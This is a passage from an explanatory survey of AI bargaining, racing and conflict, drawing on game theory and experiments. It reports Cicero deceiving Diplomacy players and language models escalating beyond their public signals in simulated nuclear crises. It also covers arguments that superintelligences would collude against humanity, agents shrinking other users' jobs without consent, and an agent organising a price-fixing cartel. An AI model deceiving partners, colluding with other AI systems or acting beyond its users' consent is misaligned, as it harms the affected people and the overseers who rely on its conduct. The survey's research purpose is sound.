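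In Powell's terms, successful sabotage stops B's chance of winning from collapsing, so B keeps its bargaining power. But B must discover the project in time and be able to do enough damage. Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and a strike on the data centres of a nuclear-armed state could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states spell out in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and make them more open to outside observation.

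States might also agree not to race. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too, so verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

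The argument depends on the lone racer getting only 2. If a state expected victory to be worth 12, it would race regardless of what its rival did, and the game would become a Prisoner's Dilemma. Katzke and Futerman give three reasons why victory would be worth so little. The race could provoke a war, the winner could lose control of its superintelligence, and the few people controlling it could overthrow democracy at home. Their argument is aimed at people who believe superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. They note that a technology powerful enough to defeat every rival army would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped control. A leader who expects to avoid these dangers could still prefer to race.

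In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find that the trust dilemma is only one of four possible situations. If both states fear a loss of control enough, both pause without needing to trust each other. If they are nearly equal in capability and fear it too little, racing is the only stable outcome. In between, they may face a trust dilemma, or the leader may pause while the state behind it races to catch up. A smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. Bargaining could therefore help before anyone has won, because a credible agreement to share the benefits of AI would reduce what each state could gain by racing.

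The likelihood of preventive war is also uncertain. Rendall and colleagues note that governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that an attack might not eliminate a rival's AI programme, and that both leading AI powers, the United States and China, have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Rendall and colleagues think this would be especially likely if a rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. Leaders will also find it easier to take the danger seriously as AI grows more capable.

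### Economic dominance without a war

A leader might not need to threaten anyone. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models two economic blocs, one of which starts with an AI lead of 3 to 24 months. The lead tends to shrink as the follower copies and invests. It tends to grow if wider use of AI reveals how to improve it, if extra income pays for more computing hardware, or if better AI speeds up further AI development.

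Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions. In about 20 per cent of them, the two blocs moved back towards equality. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62 per cent of simulations, depending on the length of the initial lead and how quickly investment responded. Self-reinforcing AI progress occurred in 96 per cent of these extreme cases.

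The percentages are not probabilities, because Sytsma drew the strength of this self-reinforcing progress evenly from a range in which about five-eighths of the values were positive. Most simulations therefore assumed from the start that a technological lead would tend to reinforce itself. Sytsma also tested what would happen if the follower waited until the leader was five times richer, then restricted the leader's access to chips and slowed its expansion. The strongest version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in only 12 per cent of cases with self-reinforcing AI progress, compared with 93 per cent of the few cases without it. Followers that want to bargain over how to share the gains should therefore do so early, while they can still affect the outcome.

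If the leader's income is a hundred times the follower's, the leader has 99 per cent of the two blocs' combined income. Sytsma stresses that this would not necessarily let the leader coerce the follower, which might still have nuclear weapons. But growth alone would have produced roughly the division in the first example above. Deterrence protects what the follower already has, but it doesn't give the follower a claim on wealth that the leader creates without the follower's help.

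### Humans as the weaker party

Humans could end up in the same position relative to AI systems. Rendall and colleagues describe a situation where humans fear that AI will gain the upper hand, while the AI expects humans to try to shut it down. Each side might then have reason to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate. The problem resembles Powell's, with humans as the side losing power. An AI system could promise them a generous share of the future, but they would have to trust it to keep that promise once it no longer needed them.

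Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that having several AI systems check each other's power would not make humanity safer. If there were twenty superintelligences with different goals, he argues, they would naturally cooperate with each other and not with humanity. They could trust each other by reasoning about each other's code, much as in a program equilibrium, but humans could not reliably do the same.

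Nate Soares of MIRI argues in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022) that an AI system that cares only about its own goals has a reason to honour a deal if the other side's cooperation depends on whether it will. If people can't distinguish an AI that will keep its word from one that won't, they will treat both alike, and the AI gains nothing by keeping its word.

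The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are more hopeful about a world with several superintelligences. If each new system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, there is a 90 per cent chance that a single winner would not share them, but if many systems survive, about a tenth of them will. Humans might also have influence as members of a coalition, as small states sometimes do. This partly answers Yudkowsky, because humans would not need to read the systems' code if some of the negotiating superintelligences cared about them.

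This reply has weaknesses too. If developers train all the systems in similar ways, the systems may all go wrong together, leaving none to speak for humans. Small states usually have something to offer a coalition, such as territory or votes, but it isn't clear what humans could offer a superintelligence that did not already care about them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that humans could also become casualties of a long conflict between AI systems, but they tentatively prefer a multipolar world.

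Such a world might not come about. In their simplest model, the first system wins outright if it can prepare an attack before the second has come into being, developed and prepared a defence. Suppose the second system starts 15 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare its defence. If the attack takes 30 days to prepare, the defence is ready in time. If the second system instead starts 60 days behind and the attack takes 6 days to prepare, the first system wins easily.

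In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how humans could lose out even if no AI system attacked anyone. He imagines companies handing over more and more of their work to AI, including management, until AI-run firms trade mainly with each other. These firms cooperate well and become extremely productive. But competition favours whatever increases production, and people gradually lose the ability to understand or stop the system. Eventually the system uses up resources people need to survive, such as drinking water and breathable air. Better bargaining between the firms would not prevent this, and might speed it up.

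Paul Christiano replied that this is mainly a failure of alignment. AI systems that served their owners would warn them that production was threatening their lives, and could help them agree on limits. Critch worries that competition can still push everyone in a bad direction, because a firm that slows down alone loses business to the others. Christiano's reply is convincing where owners can make binding agreements, which cooperative AI is meant to help with. It is less reassuring for people who own no part of these firms and whose work the firms no longer need, because an AI system can serve its owners faithfully and still leave everyone else out of the agreement.

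## What experiments and market data show about AI systems that bargain

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each leading a European power, compete for territory. Every turn they negotiate in private and then all move at once, and their promises aren't binding. Players need allies to get ahead, but only one of them can win outright. In 2022, Meta's Cicero became the first AI system to play the game at a human level.

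### Cicero's record in Diplomacy

Cicero combined a planning program with a language model (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). The planner predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversation. It assumed that people do roughly what others have done in similar positions, but lean towards moves that benefit them. It then chose a move for Cicero and, for a partner, the plausible move that would help Cicero most. The language model, trained on messages from about 40,000 human games, turned these moves into a message, such as a request for support in return for help elsewhere. Filters removed many messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or would have weakened Cicero's position.

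Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know they were facing a machine. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its opponents.

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to its partners, and Meta presents honesty as one of Cicero's tactics on its *AI Gameplay* page. Cicero's messages generally described moves it planned at the time, but it replanned after every message, so it could make a promise and then break it. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) describe a more deceptive case in *AI deception*. Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England against an invasion there.

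Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, independently tested Cicero in 24 games against people who knew that a machine was playing. The human players thought that 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of messages from other people. But when the researchers compared promised moves with actual ones, they found that Cicero broke promises to humans in 0.76 per cent of its messages, while people broke promises to each other in 1.5 per cent of theirs. These rates are rough, because only about half of the broken promises that the software flagged were real, and it could not detect betrayals of a general alliance. Still, they suggest that keeping promises more often than people do is not enough to win people's trust.

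Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but mostly through good tactics. In 180 further games between copies of Cicero, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres, the territories that decide the game. The most useful form of communication added only 0.2, which could easily have been chance. Cicero was also less persuasive than people. Human players made a move they had not planned 10.9 per cent of the time when Cicero suggested it, and 21.1 per cent of the time when another human did. Its victories are therefore weak evidence that AI can find deals that people miss.

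Cicero could play only Diplomacy, but researchers now mostly test general-purpose language models. In a 2025 tournament of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this greatly lowered their scores. Anthropic's Claude was more flexible. Kenneth Payne, one of the tournament's two researchers, later studied a setting with much higher stakes.

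### Threats and promises in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action. The signal and the action could differ, so Payne could measure how often a model did what it had announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one and told only that model.

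Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had signalled in 72 to 75 per cent of turns, and Gemini in 50 per cent. Claude's actions matched its signals in 84 per cent of turns at low levels of escalation, 27 per cent at middle levels and 40 per cent at high levels. Most of the mismatches at the middle and high levels were actions more aggressive than Claude had announced. Gemini tended to escalate further than it had signalled at every level. GPT-5.2's behaviour depended most on whether the game had a deadline. Without one, it generally signalled restraint and acted with restraint, and it lost all four of those games against other models. With a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won six of eight games.

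The models wrote often about credibility, which Claude mentioned about nine times per game. Gemini described its own unpredictability as a useful tool. But credibility did not prevent escalation. GPT-5.2 convinced its rivals that it would hold back, which encouraged them to escalate. When Claude played a copy of itself, each side had good reason to believe the other's threats, yet the game turned nuclear by the fourth turn. Across all the games, opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves.

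No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing, which weakens the case that AI systems will settle for a smaller share. In the games about a rising and a declining power, the models always argued for acting before the balance shifted, which is the motive for war that Powell describes. However, at least some of the models had read in their instructions that the opportunity might not come again, so the instructions may partly explain their arguments.

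Twenty-one games are too few for reliable win rates, and the deadlines varied along with the scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effects. The instructions also gave the leaders personalities, some of them risk-seeking. Most importantly, signals were not binding, so the simulation doesn't show how these models would behave if they could make credible commitments.

### Redirecting threats with surrogate goals

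Some threats will fail even between careful bargainers, so another approach is to make failed threats less harmful. In an example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), Alice wants Bob to leave a local market. She tells his AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob loses customers.

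Bob can give his agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that redirects threats towards something he does not care about. He tells the agent to consider it just as bad for Alice to burn $100 as to spend it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. Suppose the agent gives in to either threat 30 per cent of the time. Alice's threat costs her the same as before and is just as likely to work, but in the other 70 per cent of cases Bob's business is unharmed.

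The agent must react the same way to both threats. If it gave in to the money-burning threat only 10 per cent of the time, Alice would go back to threatening to advertise. If it gave in 50 per cent of the time, Bob would lose his market more often. Alice must also believe that the agent really has this goal. Even then she has no reason to prefer the new threat, so Bob might make the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original one.

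The scheme is attractive partly because nobody has to work out who is stronger or what a fair settlement would be. For the same reason, it doesn't increase a weak party's share, so Alice is as likely to drive Bob from the market as she was before.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4, each containing an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. They sampled 20 answers to each threat and checked whether the model gave in to money-burning as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary threat. They compared four methods:

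- a prompt that explained the surrogate goal;
- fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the desired answers;
- a three-step procedure, in which the model detected a money-burning threat, translated it into the ordinary threat, and answered the translation in a fresh conversation;
- the same three steps with a model fine-tuned for the translation.

The fresh conversation matters because a model may be less likely to give in if its context shows that the threat is harmless to its owner. Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step procedure came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse.

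The ranking changed when the researchers tested for side effects. In 1,216 scenarios, they gave the models a chance to stop money from being burned when nobody had made a threat. A model with a well-designed surrogate goal should behave as usual here. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the model reasoned before answering, and by more than 10 when it did not. The prompt also sharply lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions. Overall, the results favoured the three-step procedure.

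These models were old by the time the paper appeared. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and the strongest models they tested were GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-3.5 refused so many translations that the three-step procedure gave usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Newer models may well do better. The experiment also had no real Alice, which is a harder gap to fill. It showed that an agent can react to two threats in nearly the same way, but not that a threatener would believe this and change its threat.

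### Language models that read each other's programs

An agent can make its policy believable by letting others read it, as in a program equilibrium. Researchers had mostly studied this with hand-written programs until Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tried it with language models in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*.

The researchers first tested whether models could understand such programs. They gave models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, answering correctly 88 per cent of the time when the programs' names were hidden and 84 per cent of the time after the researchers replaced every meaningful label with a random string. Models were less accurate on programs that made random choices. An error rate of about one in eight might be acceptable when little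 is at stake, but not in a treaty between nuclear powers. The test also covered only how a program treats a reliable cooperator, not whether it would exploit a partner that made a mistake.

The researchers then had agents based on Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, write programs to play against each other. Each agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. The honest ones lost only a moderate amount to the other two types.

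In a simulation of longer competition, types of agent became more common if they scored above average and rarer if they scored below it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest agents could sustain itself, but so could a population of deceivers. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to their opponent, agents that simply maximised their score replaced all the others.

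The programs also inspected each other's code less as play went on and relied more on their opponents' past moves, so much of the cooperation may have come from repeated play rather than code-reading. Lin and colleagues independently developed a method in which a language model repeatedly revises its program in response to the other player's code, using game results and software tests as feedback. It worked well in several coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, but players' interests already largely align in such games. In both projects the programs were short and readable, unlike the AI systems that rival states would need to inspect.

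### One agent for everyone or one agent each

Agents can also fail to cooperate when nobody makes a threat and a reasonable compromise is available. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving several people with a team in which each person had their own agent. The comparison used five recent models and 77 scenarios in four settings: a shared computing budget, a queue for merging software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings.

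In the first setting, between 4 and 16 researchers wanted to run more jobs overnight than their budget allowed. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value, while separate agents achieved 30 per cent when they could message each other and 7 per cent when they could not. The gap was smaller for software changes, where the single agent achieved 92 per cent and the team 81 per cent. In the group orders and bookings, when one person made a particular request, such as a cheaper dish, the single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

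Much of this was miscoordination, not hard bargaining. As teams working on the shared budget grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In the group orders and bookings, agents nearly always sent the important request, but the agent that completed the purchase had often not received it in time. Other behaviour was more worrying. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent several times per run, though Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, so a better total could leave some users worse off. In the bookings setting, an AI judge flagged invented claims about people in more than half of the Claude teams' runs, but the researchers had not checked the judge against human judgement.

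Simple rules fixed much of the problem. When the researchers reran failed bookings and blocked each purchase until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73 per cent of cases, compared with 46 per cent in a rerun without the block. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the teams' success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the single agent's 84.3 per cent. Both fixes depended on someone with the authority to set rules for everyone, and rival states often have no such authority above them.

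Identical agents may also need help to avoid all making the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), researchers gave the nine agents in each group no number, the same number or different numbers. With different numbers, groups using the model Sol completed an average of 7.25 out of 8 jobs, compared with 6 with no number and about 5 with a shared one. Groups using a Gemini model improved similarly, but those using the model Haiku did not improve.

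The single agent in the *Worse Together* experiments worked for every user and had no interests of its own. A dominant state or company would have its own interests and the power to pursue them, so the results are not an argument for putting one system in charge.

### Collusion between pricing programs in simulations

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) found in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that pricing programs can also learn to cooperate at customers' expense. The researchers simulated competing firms whose prices were set by Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and keeps a running estimate of how much each is worth. The programs could see past prices but could not communicate, and they had no instructions to collude.

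With two firms, profits typically ended up 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. To find out why, the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its own price in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The threat of this punishment made undercutting unprofitable. Collusion weakened with more firms but did not disappear. In the main example, the percentage fell from 85 with two firms to 64 with three and 56 with four.

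One objection is that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. Even at one price change a minute, 500,000 rounds would take almost a year, and real markets would change in the meantime. Another is that some high prices may come from poor learning. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing*, by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, studied programs that gave no weight to future profits, so later punishment could not deter them. Prices could still approach the monopoly level if the programs learned only from the prices they had charged. When the programs also worked out what other prices would have earned, competition returned.

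Language models don't need such long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents based on GPT-4 set prices in a similar simulated market. The agents reached prices well above the competitive level within runs of 300 rounds, again without instructions to collude. Small, apparently harmless changes to their instructions greatly affected how high prices went. The agents' written plans also included concerns about starting a price war.

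More recent agents have colluded openly. In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, reported on a simulation in which models ran competing vending machines. Claude Opus 4.6 was told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It proposed to its competitors that they all fix prices, and they raised theirs. The simulation shows that a capable model can organise a cartel when told to pursue profit by any means, but not how often businesses' own agents do so.

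### Higher prices in real markets

The best-known market evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) used sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals, to infer which stations had bought the software. Profit margins rose by about 9 per cent on average after adoption, but only at stations with competitors nearby.

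The most revealing evidence came from areas with exactly two stations, where margins did not change when only one station adopted the software but rose by 28 per cent when both did. If the software had only helped each station understand its customers, a station should have gained from adopting it alone. The increase also began only about a year after both had adopted it, which fits the programs slowly learning not to undercut each other. But the researchers could not inspect the software, so they could not confirm that it punished price cuts as Calvano's programs did.

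Evidence from American rental housing points to the same conclusion. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim studied landlords who used software to set rents. Some of the effect was ordinary efficiency, because these landlords raised rents faster in booms and cut them faster in slumps. But the pattern of rents fitted coordination better than independent competition, and the researchers estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the average rent in affected buildings. Many landlords relied on the same software company, so coordination did not require separate AI systems to learn to cooperate.

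Prices can also rise without collusion. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, found that some online retailers could change prices several times a day while others did so only once a week. If a slow firm knows that a faster rival will automatically respond to any price cut, it has less reason to cut its price. Both can then charge more, even if neither firm's program has learned to collude. The result for customers is much the same as under collusion, and a law that forbids only agreements between firms would not prevent it.
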